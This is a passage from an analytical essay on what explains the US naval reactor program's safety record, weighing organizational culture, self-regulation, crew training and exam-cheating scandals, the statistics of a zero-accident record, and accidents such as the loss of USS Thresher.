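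Bierly and Spender's answer was culture, meaning the crew's shared habits and assumptions, which they traced to Rickover. *Culture and High Reliability*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode about their article, explains that in their model culture and formal structure reinforce each other. If every officer has learned the same engineering and the same way of questioning a reading, headquarters can delegate a decision and still expect roughly the answer it would have given itself. Centralization and delegation can then coexist because headquarters exercises most of its control in advance, through selection, training and procedures.

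This explanation is a useful correction to the picture of a headquarters that decides everything, because headquarters decides almost nothing during an emergency at sea. The reactor's safety then depends on what the crew have learned. But the explanation also attributes some of the safety record to training, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of central ownership.

The evidence for this view is limited. The podcast introduces both men as qualified nuclear officers of the US Navy, while the article mentions only their naval service. Insiders know things about daily life on a submarine that no visitor would see, and secrecy leaves few other witnesses. But people who succeeded in a demanding organization are likely to think well of its demands, and the article's writers did not include anyone who failed or left in disgust. The article also relies on the official history by Duncan. Most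 importantly, it studies one successful organization without comparing it with a similar one that had failed, so its method could not show whether a similar culture also exists in organizations that had accidents.

### Who checks the office?

The main objection to the arrangement is that the program regulates itself. The person responsible for giving the Navy working reactors also decides whether they are safe enough, and these duties can conflict. Program officials admitted in 2003 that they felt the same pressure as everyone else to do more with less, and that they always had to balance safety and productivity. Critics could also use the story of the interlocks as evidence against the arrangement, because the man who wanted the prototype to run chose which protections it could do without.

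Congress had already dealt with this conflict in civilian nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until 1974, when Congress abolished it, partly because of that conflict, and gave regulation to a separate agency. The naval program kept both functions. At the hearing where Bowman testified, the committee also heard from another respected organization, the Aerospace Corporation, which checks space launches for the Air Force. Its witness described a different arrangement, in which his organization was completely separate from the programs it oversaw.

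Rickover's own rules partly support the critics. His seventh rule is that work needs checking "by an independent source", and he blamed much of the government's poor work on a lack of impartial review. He applied the rule strictly to everyone below him. For the program as a whole, he told Congress that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, independently reviewed the safety of his ships. Such review is a real check on the engineering, because outside specialists may notice what the program's engineers missed. But it is weaker than civilian regulation, because the director still sets and enforces the rules.

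Some of the outside praise is less independent than it looks. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) advises the Energy Department on safety at its nuclear weapons sites but has no authority over the naval program. In a September 2003 letter to Bowman, it praised the program's "continuing high degree of commitment" to protecting the public (DNFSB 2003). The board was responding to reports the program had written about itself. Some of the board's members and staff had also worked for the program, and one member had spent 12 years as a contractor to it. This experience made them well qualified to judge the program, but it also meant they had learned from the program what good practice looks like.

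Self-reporting can let small errors through. Rickover told Congress in 1979 that nobody in the program had exceeded an annual radiation dose of 5 rem since 1967. The program's 2026 report on radiation exposure gives the year as 1969. The discrepancy is minor and may only be careless drafting, but an outside regulator with its own records might have caught it.

Defenders reply that the program's people answer to different chains of command. The crews belong to the fleet, and their captains answer to fleet commanders for the whole ship. In Rickover's time, the Chief of Naval Operations established the boards that examined the crews. The laboratories and training reactors belong to the Energy Department, which has its own secretary and its own committees in Congress. A director who wanted to hide a serious fault would need people with different superiors to keep quiet, including sailors who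 live near the reactor.

This makes a cover-up unlikely, but it offers less protection against an honest mistake that everyone shares. Both chains led to the director, Rickover, who reviewed the results of all the inspections, including those by the fleet's boards. The examiners had also learned about reactors in the program's own schools. If the program was wrong about how its reactors behave, the crews, inspectors and engineers might all make the same mistake.

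The laboratory contracts are a better defense against pressure to cut corners. In 2003 the program paid the companies that ran the laboratories a fee fixed in advance, with no bonus for finishing early, so they gained nothing by rushing a test. Shipbuilding contracts rewarded yards for beating their cost and schedule targets, which is one reason to keep representatives in the yards who can stop the work.

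### Did it all depend on Rickover?

The other serious worry about technical ownership is that it may really have meant control by one domineering man. For decades, Rickover personally interviewed every officer who wanted to join, although senior naval officers repeatedly asked him to stop. He rejected candidates with good grades if he did not trust them to run a reactor under strain. The last rule in his article on management is that the man in charge must, figuratively, be ready to "kill his own child" if the facts require it. Few managers could work this way, and fewer would have a Congress willing to protect them while they did. Yang concludes that there is no substitute for talented people who are responsible for results. If that is right, another organization could copy the structure exactly and still not be as safe.

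Rickover himself evidently believed that others could learn to manage reactors well, even in a private company without him or the Navy's chain of command. In 1983 the owner of Three Mile Island asked him to assess the company that would run its undamaged reactor, Unit 1. He judged the company by the soundness of its organization and its senior managers, and concluded that it had the competence and integrity to operate safely (Rickover 1983, *Rickover's Assessment of Three Mile Island*).

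The strongest evidence that the safety record did not depend on Rickover's presence is that it has continued since he retired in 1982. The Navy's ships had accumulated a little over 1,800 reactor-years by May 1979, and the program's total passed 7,600 by the end of 2024, so roughly two-thirds of its experience dates from after his retirement. Seven directors have followed him, and almost everyone he interviewed has now retired too. But his successors inherited and kept the conservative designs and demanding schools as well as the system of ownership, so the record since 1982 does not show how much each contributed to safety.

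## The view that training and operating discipline made the reactors safe

A third explanation is that the reactors were safe mostly because of their crews. When something breaks at sea, whoever is on watch has to deal with it, even though they may have little experience. In 1979 Rickover told Congress that he went on the first sea trials of every nuclear ship, and that more than half the crew on these trials had never been to sea before. He still expected them to run the plant through its full range with no outside advice.

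The program relies largely on examinations to judge whether its training works, and the Navy has caught groups of sailors cheating on them. These cases give outsiders a rare look at how well the system works, outside testimony prepared for Congress.

### From selection to command

Officers must be college graduates with technical training. Several of Rickover's senior staff interviewed each candidate before Rickover did. Critics wanted him to set academic requirements instead and let the training course eliminate anyone unsuitable. He answered that college grades had lost much of their meaning, and that interviews could predict who would fail the course. The interviews have continued since his death, and Houston told the Senate in 2026 that he personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates.

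Enlisted recruits in 1979 needed a high school diploma, at least a C in a year of algebra and good scores on two aptitude tests. The program also looked for signs of unreliability. Frequent traffic violations could keep a recruit out, and anyone who used illegal drugs after joining the Navy permanently lost the right to operate a reactor.

Both groups then spend 24 weeks at Nuclear Power School in Charleston, where officers study at graduate level and enlisted sailors at first-year college level. Rickover's testimony describes the teaching in far more detail than the program's recent publications, though some of the teaching has surely changed since. When he testified, the course had about 700 hours of classes, an examination roughly every ten days and a four-hour written final. Multiple-choice and true-or-false questions were banned, so students had to write explanations and work through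 calculations. New instructors spent about three months preparing, and began by taking the course they would teach.

The next 24 weeks take place at a prototype or on a moored training ship. In 1979 students started in the classroom, then went into the hull and traced each system by hand until they could sketch it from memory. They spent around four hours on each of about 60 systems, learning it and answering an instructor's questions about it. Students then stood watches under an instructor, who stopped them if they began to make a mistake. At one prototype an officer stood at least 180 hours of these watches, 70 percent of them at stations other than his own, to get a feel for the whole plant. To qualify, he had to pass a long written examination, an oral board and a final watch graded independently by three people, all of whom had to pass him.

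Rickover insisted that students train on an operating reactor at this stage. He said that on a simulator, the instructor corrects a mistake by flipping a switch back, and the student learns to expect no consequences. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, students now also train on simulators, including large replicas of submarine engine rooms, but they must all still qualify on an operating reactor before going to sea.

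Despite that qualification, sailors and officers who join a ship must requalify completely on its plant, and they keep attending lectures and drills afterward. Every officer must later pass the engineer's examination, a comprehensive test that headquarters administers. Before commanding a nuclear-powered ship, an officer must also complete a course in plant operations at headquarters, and so must satisfy the engineers responsible for the reactor's design.

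It is hard to separate the effect of the training on reactor safety from the effect of choosing strong recruits. An appendix on the program, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes an effort to "skim the cream" from sources that were already competitive. People that capable might have run reactors safely after a shorter course. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also found the Navy's program similar to the training for the first operators of new civilian plants, but noted that every enlisted operator on a ship had qualified in his specialty, whereas the commission licenses only control room operators and their supervisors.

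### Knowing why as well as what

Rickover wanted operators to understand the reasons for what they did. Before a student started a pump, the instructor would ask what each step in the procedure was for, what would happen if the student skipped it, and what else in the plant it would affect. The instructor could tell from the answers whether the student understood the step or had only memorized which valve to open.

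This matters most during what the Navy calls a casualty, an equipment failure or other emergency in the plant. Engineers write casualty procedures in advance, and each one assumes the operator has correctly identified the fault. The Navy keeps its procedures secret, but a stuck relief valve, which can occur in any pressurized-water reactor, shows how an operator could choose the wrong one.

The loop that cools the reactor is connected to a tank called the pressurizer, which holds water with steam above it. The steam keeps the loop under pressure. If a pipe in the loop leaks, water drains from the pressurizer to replace what escaped, so the water level and the pressure both fall, and the operator should add water. If the pressurizer is filling up instead, operators usually cut back the water supply, because a full tank has no steam left to absorb changes in pressure.

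Suppose that a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer sticks open. Steam escapes and the pressure falls. Water boils at about 636 degrees Fahrenheit at 2,000 pounds per square inch but at only 545 degrees at 1,000, so if the water in the loop is at 550 degrees, it will start to boil when the pressure drops to about 1,050 pounds. The steam bubbles take up more room than the water did and push water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rises even though the plant is losing water. An operator who looks only at the level will cut back the water supply, and the core may eventually boil dry.

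A watchstander who knows the theory can see that too much water does not explain these readings, because it would squeeze the steam cushion and push the pressure up, and the pressure is falling. The watchstander can compare the loop's temperature with the boiling point at the current pressure and conclude that the water must be boiling. The watchstander can then report that the procedure does not fit, and the officer in charge can keep the water flowing and order someone to close a second valve that isolates the stuck one. Knowing the theory does not guarantee this result, since Navy-trained operators at Three Mile Island saw much the same readings in 1979 and cut back the water.

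Knowing why is also in slight tension with Rickover's demand for strict compliance with written procedures. Burnham writes in *Learning from a zero-incident industry* that nobody could depart from a procedure without formal approval from the chain of command. The two rules are compatible if operators use theory to choose the right procedure and to raise the alarm when none fits, and leave the decision to improvise to someone senior. But referring the decision upward takes time, which a crew may not have. The reactors' stability gives the crew some time in an ordinary disturbance, so the designers may deserve part of the credit for the crews' good decisions.

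### Operating habits

Burnham, a retired Navy commander who joined a consultancy, recommended the Navy's methods to the oil and gas industry. He describes habits meant to expose mistakes before they affect the machinery. For example, anyone who receives an order repeats it word for word before touching the controls. If an officer orders pump 1 stopped and the operator repeats "pump 2", the officer hears the error while both pumps are still running.

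The Navy expects crew members to step in when a shipmate is about to make a mistake, a practice it calls forceful backup. They are also expected to give orders loudly enough for others nearby to hear and check them. Before each operation, they should ask themselves what could go wrong and what the first signs would be.

This kind of backup works only if a junior sailor is willing to interrupt a senior one. Burnham has a commercial interest in the method and offers no data on how often juniors do so. *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations*, published in the journal *Management Science*, provides some support. It drew on observations of two nuclear-powered carriers and found that even people at the lowest levels could make important decisions. That finding concerns the carriers as organizations, so it is only indirect evidence about their reactor crews.

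Crews also practice handling emergencies on the ship's own reactor. A civilian reactor typically runs at full power for months, but Power Magazine notes that naval crews often put theirs into abnormal conditions, or cycle them, for training. A Navy operator therefore gets far more practice than a civilian one at starting up, shutting down and recovering from trouble. This practice may be one of the program's largest advantages over civilian plants, although each drill disturbs a real reactor and so carries some risk.

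Finally, the fleet's examining boards and the program's own inspectors both visit the ship to check the crew, so the captain is never the only judge of whether the training has worked. These visits also give captains a strong reason to want good scores.

### Cheating aboard USS *Memphis*

In November 2010 Navy leaders learned that a junior officer on the attack submarine USS *Memphis* had the answer key to a training exam in an email account. On November 18 the squadron's commander relieved the captain, Charles Maher, citing a loss of confidence in his ability to command, according to The Day's *USS Memphis commanding officer relieved of duty* (2010).

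The Associated Press' *Exam cheating scandal hits Navy sub* draws on the Navy's investigation report, which the agency obtained through a freedom of information request. Sailors had received answers by email before qualification exams, taken tests with no proctor in the room and openly asked officers for the answer keys. The Navy punished 13 people, about a tenth of the crew, and only three of them returned to the submarine for its last deployment. The Navy held Maher responsible for the atmosphere on board, though nobody accused him of cheating.

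Some of the mechanical operators cheated partly because the examinations were badly written, with questions that did not match the answers the graders expected. Five of eight sailors stopped using the answer keys once this problem was fixed. The investigators suggested putting a proctor in every qualification examination, but the Navy let individual commanders decide what to change.

People disagree about how common the cheating was. Thomas Dougan, a spokesman for the program, said that 16,000 nuclear-trained people took several examinations a year, and that on average one or two cases a year led to someone losing their nuclear qualifications. Three former submarine officers told the Associated Press that cheating was widespread. One of them, Christopher Brownfield, who had written a book about his service on USS *Hartford*, said that his superiors had urged him to accept an answer key and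 that cheating on the ship was "almost universal". He said he had heard similar stories from members of about a dozen other crews while working as an instructor in 2005. Dougan's figure is consistent with widespread cheating, because it includes only people who were caught. But most of the former officers' evidence is secondhand, and two of the three would not give their names.

A *Memphis* crew member also complained to the Navy that his shipmates' punishment was unfair because cheating was pervasive. The Associated Press' *Navy exam-cheating may fall into 'grey area'* reports that the commander of the Atlantic submarine force recommended closing the case as unsubstantiated. Brownfield said that investigators had never contacted him. But in September 2010, two months before the *Memphis* case broke, Kirkland Donald, then the program's director, had emailed the Chief of Naval Operations about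 Brownfield's book and written, "I wish I could tell you that we solved the problem".

### Cheating among the instructors at Charleston

The next known case was larger and involved instructors. John Richardson, then the program's director, first described it publicly on February 4, 2014 (U.S. Department of Defense, *Department of Defense Press Briefing with Chief of Naval Operations Adm. Greenert*, 2014). Senior enlisted instructors in Charleston had allegedly shared answers to a written examination that qualified them for one position on the 11-person team that ran a training reactor. They had all qualified before, first as students and then at sea, and Richardson said he had seen no sign that current students had received answers.

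The investigation showed that the cheating had been going on since at least 2007. *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) reports that somebody had taken all five versions of the engineering watch supervisor's exam from a Navy computer, with the answers to all 600 questions. The cheaters called them the "Pencil Files" and shared them on disks, thumb drives and personal email. They also told each other which version was coming next. The versions came up in a predictable order and had hardly changed since 2004, although written rules required frequent changes. Rickover's program had restricted the reuse of questions at its prototypes as early as 1979, so it had understood this danger for decades.

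The investigation implicated 78 sailors. The Navy removed 34 from the program and began discharging them. It suspended the punishment of two others who had played a minimal part. Richardson cleared 32. The remaining ten, whom he called the ringleaders, were still under criminal investigation that August. Richardson gave one officer a verbal warning for poor oversight of the examinations.

A sailor exposed the scheme by reporting it to his superiors. At the briefing, Richardson said the sailor had acted out of integrity. The investigators later found that news reports about cheating at an Air Force nuclear missile base in Montana had made the sailor more afraid of being caught. Bradley (2014), in *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation*, adds that he had hesitated because he thought the cheating was widespread. Seven others who knew about it said they had kept quiet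 for fear of repercussions, so the practice of forceful backup had evidently not extended to exams.

The training reactors were already shut down for maintenance, and Richardson kept them shut down until he was satisfied with the corrections. The Navy tightened its control of the examinations, and Richardson promised more ethics training and less pressure on the roughly 300 instructors.

### Ritual or working system?

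These cases may show that written examinations had become a ritual to get through before returning to real work. Brownfield said the nuclear test on his submarine had become so difficult that it had no bearing on what people did each day. The mismatched answers on *Memphis* and the stale questions in Charleston suggest that some of the people in charge had also stopped taking the examinations seriously. John Fischer, a former officer who had helped oversee the examinations, said they were deliberately hard enough for some people to fail, so that the Navy could see where training was weak. If everyone had the answers, the examinations would be worse than none, because the Navy would see good scores and conclude that nothing needed fixing.

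Richardson thought the system had worked because a sailor came forward and the Navy responded within days. Besides the written test, the instructors also had to pass an oral board and an evaluated watch, and those results appeared to be valid. Inspectors had seen no major problems with how the instructors did their jobs.

The way the Charleston case came to light does not support him very well. He told reporters that the program tries to find problems while they are still small, but the cheating lasted at least seven years and came out partly because of a scandal in another service. At his request, the Navy's inspector general had by then been reviewing the program's training and examinations for about four months without exposing it. The severe punishments show only how the Navy responds once someone has reported cheating.

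The ritual reading does not easily explain why the reactors kept running without an accident. Even the former officers who called cheating common did not think it made the reactors unsafe. The instructors may have already known the material, having qualified twice before. Or the oral boards and evaluated watches may also have been too easy, and nothing happened that would have exposed the people who should have failed them.

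A fair test would give known cheaters and their honest colleagues a new written examination without warning, then put both groups through casualty drills graded by people who did not know who had cheated. If the cheaters did as well as their colleagues on both, they knew their jobs and the old examination was redundant. If they did badly on paper but well in the drills, the old examination was testing the wrong things. Poor results in the drills would be the most worrying, because they would mean the other two hurdles had also failed. The Navy did retest instructors in Charleston in 2014, but only those whom nobody had implicated.

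The Navy probably already has records that would also help. A sharp fall in pass rates after Charleston replaced its old questions would suggest that many earlier passes were false. It would be useful to know how each cheating case since the 1990s came to light and how long it had lasted. If the system works as Richardson described, inspectors should have found most of these cases within months, without an informer.

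Until someone publishes such evidence, the Charleston case weakens the training explanation in one way. For at least seven years, an unknown number of supervisors on a working reactor held their positions partly because of a stolen answer key, and the safety record did not suffer. The record therefore did not depend on honest results on that examination. It may still have depended on the live watches, drills and habits of speech, but a reactor that tolerates most mistakes would also make weaknesses in its operators harder to see.

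## The view that the record proves less than is claimed

The explanations based on caution, ownership and training all depend on the safety record being good enough to need a special cause. A skeptic can accept that no naval reactor has melted down and still doubt that the record is that good. The program's definition of an accident leaves out a great deal, and zero accidents is weaker evidence than it sounds. Outsiders cannot see most of the data, and nuclear-powered ships also have serious accidents that begin outside the reactor.

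### What the definition leaves out

The program's claim is consistent with any number of harmless leaks, and the Navy has acknowledged some. In August 2008 it disclosed that the submarine USS *Houston* had leaked slightly radioactive water for about two years, including during visits to Japan. It put the total radioactivity released at less than half a millionth of a curie. A 1989 Greenpeace list of naval accidents includes a spill of about 500 gallons of coolant into the Thames River in Connecticut in December 1971, during a transfer from USS *Dace* to a support ship. The volume of a spill is a poor guide to its radioactivity. By the program's figures, all of the program's releases near shore that year, which should include the *Dace* water, came to less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity.

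The program responds to worries about contamination by saying that searches find very little of it. Mueller and colleagues report that none of about 1,300 harbor sediment samples in 2025 contained detectable cobalt-60, though samples from around a few piers had contained low levels in earlier years. The Navy closed its Charleston and Mare Island shipyards in 1996, after each had done more than 30 years of nuclear work. Workers analyzed over 40,000 samples at each yard and had to clean up 2 or 3 microcuries of radioactivity per yard, about as much as in a household smoke detector. The Environmental Protection Agency and the states did their own checks and agreed with the results.

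A 1955 injury is harder to reconcile with the program's handbook, which claims that no release of radioactivity has ever harmed human health. A radioactive particle got into the ear canal of a worker at one of the program's laboratory or prototype sites and stayed there for about nine days. The worker lost 65 percent of the hearing in that ear and won a compensation claim in 1959, according to Mueller and colleagues' report on those sites. The handbook's claim is consistent with this case only if "release" means radioactivity that escapes from a site or ship. That is a normal use of the word in the nuclear industry, but most readers would probably take the claim to cover injured workers too.

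### The loss of USS *Thresher*

The most serious omission is the loss of USS *Thresher*, which sank on April 10, 1963, during a deep test dive after a stay in the shipyard. Eccles (2014) recalled in *A Culture of Safety*, a talk to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, that all 112 crew and 17 civilians died.

Nobody knows exactly what happened to *Thresher*. The Navy's court of inquiry thought that a seawater pipe in the engine room had probably failed, and that the spray had shorted out electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The crew told an escort ship that they had a minor difficulty and were trying to blow, which means forcing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air. Dockside tests on a sister ship later showed that moisture in the compressed air could freeze and block the flow within seconds. If that happened on *Thresher*, the crew's best remaining chance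 was to drive the ship upward with its propeller, which required the reactor.

Restarting a reactor after an automatic shutdown took several minutes. Operating procedures at the time also required crews to shut off the main steam lines, because drawing more steam could cool the reactor too fast. This protected the plant, but it kept the crew from using the steam still in the generators to push the ship toward the surface. *Thresher* was already near the greatest depth it was designed for, and it sank until water pressure crushed its hull.

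Bruce Rule, a Navy acoustics analyst who studied underwater recordings of the sinking, later argued that no major flooding occurred before the hull collapsed. In his account, an electrical failure stopped the main coolant pumps, and their loss shut down the reactor. That would put the shutdown much closer to the start of the disaster. On either account, rules written to protect the reactor may have helped to sink the ship. The program afterward adopted a faster restart procedure and let crews draw some steam after a shutdown, which suggests it considered the old rules too restrictive.

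The program can reply that the reactor shut down as designed and has stayed intact on the seabed. The most contaminated sediment sample that surveyors took in 1998 from around the wrecks of *Thresher* and USS *Scorpion* contained 2.02 picocuries (trillionths of a curie) of cobalt-60 per gram, less than a tenth of the natural radioactivity in the same mud. Rickover told Congress that the Navy's whole approach to designing, building and inspecting submarines, rather than any single joint or component, was to blame for the loss of *Thresher*. He had an interest in saying so, because the pipes and air system were mostly other people's responsibility. But the inquiry had good evidence of poor workmanship. Before the sinking, inspectors had tested a sample of the ship's brazed pipe joints with ultrasound and found about one in seven below standard.

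The Navy responded in 1963 with a program called SUBSAFE, which Eccles says is meant to provide "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull will keep water out and that the crew can recover if some gets in. Workers must use the correct material, install it correctly and keep evidence of both, such as test results that others can check. Auditors inspect each ship before its sea trials, and separately inspect the yards and other facilities.

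SUBSAFE also has an impressive record. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost only *Scorpion*, which had not received full SUBSAFE certification and sank in 1968 for reasons that remain disputed. This matters for the argument about central ownership because SUBSAFE divides authority that Naval Reactors combines. Certification involves the manager responsible for delivering the submarine, an independent technical authority, and an independent safety and quality authority. Two very different structures have thus gone decades without the disaster each was meant to prevent. But both use strict paperwork and frequent audits, and they share shipyards and crews.

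Neither program has ended bad workmanship. In October 2024 the Navy told Congress that it had found faulty welds on a carrier and two new submarines from the Newport News shipyard, according to *Navy identifies three vessels impacted by faulty shipyard weld work* (Ziezulewicz, 2024). The Navy said the welds were not on parts that affected the ships' safety, but it was reviewing at least 23 ships.

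### How much zero accidents can prove

Serious reactor accidents are rare, so even a fairly unsafe fleet could go a long time without one. Suppose that every reactor has the same chance *r* of an accident each year and that accidents are independent. The chance of no accidents in *N* reactor-years is then e^(−*rN*), which falls to 5 percent when *rN* is about 3. A fleet that averages one accident in every 2,500 reactor-years would therefore have about a 5 percent chance of going 7,600 reactor-years without one.

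Statisticians call this figure the 95 percent upper bound. It is the highest accident rate still reasonably compatible with the record, because at any higher rate the chance of a clean record would be less than one in twenty. The true rate may be far lower. The table below shows what several possible rates would mean for the past record and for a fleet of 97 reactors.

| True accident rate, per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 7,600 reactor-years | Chance of a clean record | Average time between accidents, with 97 reactors |
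|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.6 | 0.05% | 10 years |
| 1 in 2,500 | 3.0 | 5% | 26 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.76 | 47% | 103 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08 | 93% | about 1,000 years |

The record is strong evidence that the Navy's reactors have an accident rate below one in 1,000 per year, but it is little help in telling a good program from an extraordinary one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses one in 10,000 per year as a benchmark for core damage in civilian plants. If the Navy's reactors had only just met this benchmark, they would still have had a nearly even chance of a spotless record. To rule out that rate with 95 percent confidence, the program would need about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, which would take the present fleet another 230 years.

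The calculation also favors the program because it treats each reactor-year as a separate and equally hard test. The Navy's reactors belong to a few closely related designs, and their crews follow the same procedures. A design flaw that appears only after 30 years would not show up in thousands of reactor-years on younger reactors, and it might then appear in many ships at about the same time. The first Virginia-class submarine entered service in 2004, so no reactor of that class has yet reached the last decade of its planned 33 years.

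Some reactor-years are also more demanding than others. A reactor at sea changes power often, while very little can go wrong with one that has been shut down for months in a shipyard. *15,000 operational days lost due to US submarine maintenance delays, GAO finds* (Peck, 2026) describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress. The days lost over ten years add up to about 41 submarine-years. If the program counts time in the yard as service, these delays make up about 4 percent of the reactor-years it added in that decade, and scheduled maintenance must account for much more. Naval reactors also spend most of their time well below full power, which leaves less heat to remove after a shutdown. But a year of war patrols or drills may be harder on a reactor than a year of steady running in a power station.

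The best reply is that engineers have more evidence than a count of accidents. Mueller and colleagues report that the traces of fission products in the coolant come from uranium impurities in the reactor's structural metal, and that the fuel elements retain the fission products they produce. Cracked fuel is far more common than melted fuel, and civilian plants find leaking fuel rods fairly often. If no naval fuel element has leaked, the fuel probably has a wide margin of safety. Examinations of spent cores in Idaho provide a further check. This evidence shows more about the strength of the fuel than about how close a crew has ever come to losing all cooling.

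A count of near misses would help a great deal in estimating the risk of an accident. Suppose a hundred reactors had each lost one of two cooling systems over the years, and the second had always worked. An analyst could use those hundred cases to estimate how often both would fail together. The program must have such records, but it does not publish them.

### What the program publishes and what it keeps secret

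Civilian plants must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a report whenever a reactor shuts down unexpectedly or a safety system fails, and anyone can read most of these reports. The Navy classifies the equivalent information about its ships and can be slow to release even old records. Most of the *Thresher* inquiry stayed secret until 2020, when the Navy began releasing the documents after James Bryant, a retired submarine captain, sued for them.

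Most of what the program publishes is about radiation doses and injuries. For 2025, Mueller and colleagues give a combined dose of 104 rem for everyone monitored in the fleet (an average of 0.006 rem per person) and 236 rem for everyone in the shipyards (an average of 0.009 rem). The total was about 2 percent of its 1966 peak, although the Navy now has 17 percent more nuclear ships. Staff at the laboratories and prototypes received another 25.4 rem in total. Nobody in the program has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979.

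These figures are excellent, and they show that the shielding works and that the yards handle radioactive parts carefully. They are much weaker evidence about the risk of accidents, because a crew could come within minutes of damaging a core, recover, and finish the day with normal dosimeter readings.

The occupational safety figures are also good but even less relevant. Mueller and colleagues report 0.73 recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked in 2025, against 2.6 for general industry in 2024, and no work-related deaths at the program's Energy Department sites in 40 years. The figures cover non-nuclear hazards at the laboratories and the Charleston training site, but not the fleet or the shipyards. Many of these workers are engineers, who would be safer than the average worker under almost any management.

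The program also decides what its published figures include. It calls the more serious radiological mistakes "incidents", and over the years has widened the definition to include smaller and smaller errors. Mueller and colleagues explain that this kept people's attention on the remaining problems, and concede that nobody can measure progress by counting incidents. They rely instead on an Energy Department threshold that has hardly changed, which requires a formal investigation when someone receives an external dose of 10 rem or more. No event in the program has ever met it. The threshold is useful because it is stable, but it applies only to radiation doses and would miss most near accidents in a reactor.

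Compensation claims show how much such decisions can matter. Mueller and colleagues' table lists 1,902 claims for radiation injury from the fleet and shipyards, of which 73 succeeded. The Navy considers all 73 awards unjustified. In 2020 the program discovered that its data from the Department of Veterans Affairs had been incomplete, and it added 43 successful claims. In 2023 it stopped adding new veterans' claims to the table, after a law expanding benefits for toxic exposure led to a surge of them. In 2025 alone, veterans filed 1,640 claims and won 128, more than the total number of successful claims in the table.

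The program says it left them out because the awards have no medical or scientific basis. It may well be right, because 89 percent of the lifetime doses involved were below 1 rem, and the highest was 6 rem. It also disclosed the change and the new numbers in a footnote. Still, anyone who read only the table would conclude that claims had almost stopped.

Outsiders have examined parts of this system and mostly praised it. In 1983 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health studied the Portsmouth shipyard and judged the chance of unreported accidents or exposures there "extremely small". In 1991 the GAO concluded after a 14-month review that the program's laboratories measured and reported doses accurately. But these reviews are decades old, and the Environmental Protection Agency's latest harbor surveys date from 2005.

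More recent checks are narrower. Washington State and the Navy jointly sampled the environment around the Puget Sound yard in 2024 and 2025. A New York permit requires the Knolls site to make its discharge reports public, according to Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Environmental Reports and Permits*. In 2024, researchers at Johns Hopkins University published studies of 437,937 shipyard workers and found that those who worked with radiation died of cancer less often than those who did not. They also found a higher relative risk for some cancers of the airways, but thought smoking and asbestos could have affected this result. The GAO still audits the program, but its 2026 review covered the cost of cleaning up old facilities, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Naval reactor office could save billions partnering with EM, but risk involved* (2026). None of this work measures how often a reactor at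 sea has come close to an accident.

The program defends its secrecy by arguing that details of how its reactors behave and fail would help an enemy find or disable the ships. That is a good reason not to publish those details in full, but it does not rule out giving rough totals for unplanned shutdowns or failures of safety equipment. Secrecy also casts less doubt on the record than skeptics sometimes suggest, because a melted core would be hard to hide. It would put a ship out of service for years and leave radioactive traces that workers would have to clean up, so too many people would know about it. Any undisclosed events are therefore more likely to be near misses than accidents.

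### Groundings and collisions

Nuclear submarines run into things fairly often. In February 2001 USS *Greeneville* surfaced beneath a Japanese fishery training ship, the *Ehime Maru*, and sank it, killing nine people. USS *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at high speed in January 2005, killing one sailor. USS *Connecticut* hit another in 2021 and is only now returning to service, according to *US Navy Submarine To Return To Service After A Disastrous Last Trip* (Williams, 2026), an article on the technology site SlashGear.

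In the latest case, on October 14, 2026, the Navy removed the captain of the submarine USS *South Dakota*, Daniel Goodwin, along with its second-in-command and its most senior enlisted sailor. Goodwin had taken command on June 30. *USS South Dakota Command Triad Relieved After October Grounding, Congressman Says* (Burchett and LaGrone, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the ship's rudder had touched bottom in a "soft grounding". Some early descriptions called the event a collision, but members of Congress and most of the press call it a grounding.

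Slayton (2026), in *Entire command team of USS South Dakota relieved following grounding incident*, adds that a sailor on board received a medal for his response to a navigational hazard in September. His family wrote that he noticed the bottom was too close and warned the crew in time to save the submarine. If so, the Navy's practice of forceful backup worked, but only after someone had let the submarine get into danger. It is unclear whether this was the same event as the grounding, or whether the submarine was damaged.

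The House Armed Services Committee heard nothing for nearly a month. *USS South Dakota command triad fired, draws ire of congressmen* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Navy had confirmed the firings to a journalist without notifying lawmakers. Two members of Congress wrote to the Navy's leaders to complain and to ask whether the incident had exposed wider problems with training.

The program can fairly reply that the fleet is responsible for navigation. These accidents are also some of the best public evidence that the plants are tough. *San Francisco*'s accident wrecked its bow and injured most of its crew, but the submarine returned to Guam under its own power.

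But the accidents weaken the case for attributing the safety record mainly to the quality of the crews, because a submarine's captain and most of its officers have passed through the program's interviews, schools and examinations and bring the same habits to the control room. Paradies (2025) makes a similar point in *High-Reliability Organization Misconceptions*, drawing on his experience as an officer on two nuclear cruisers. He calls the reactor safety record amazing but the industrial safety of nuclear ships "pretty average". He thinks the two differ because an organization can be outstanding at only a few things, and the Navy chose reactor safety.

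The comparison is not entirely fair to the crews. Seabed charts have gaps and other ships act unpredictably, whereas a reactor follows physics that its designers know well. A submarine that strays off course may also have little room to recover, while the reactor's design corrects many small disturbances automatically. But these differences suggest that good crews are not enough, and that much of the reactors' safety comes from the plant's design and close oversight by headquarters.

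## What other reactor and spacecraft programs show about the cause

Four other programs that had fatal or very costly accidents shared some of Naval Reactors' practices but lacked others, so comparing them can help separate the effects of caution, ownership and training. The Soviet navy put similar reactors into the same kind of ship. The US Army ran a small reactor at the Idaho test station that also held the *Nautilus* prototype. The owner of Three Mile Island hired Navy-trained operators, and NASA studied the program's methods to borrow them.

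### Soviet submarines

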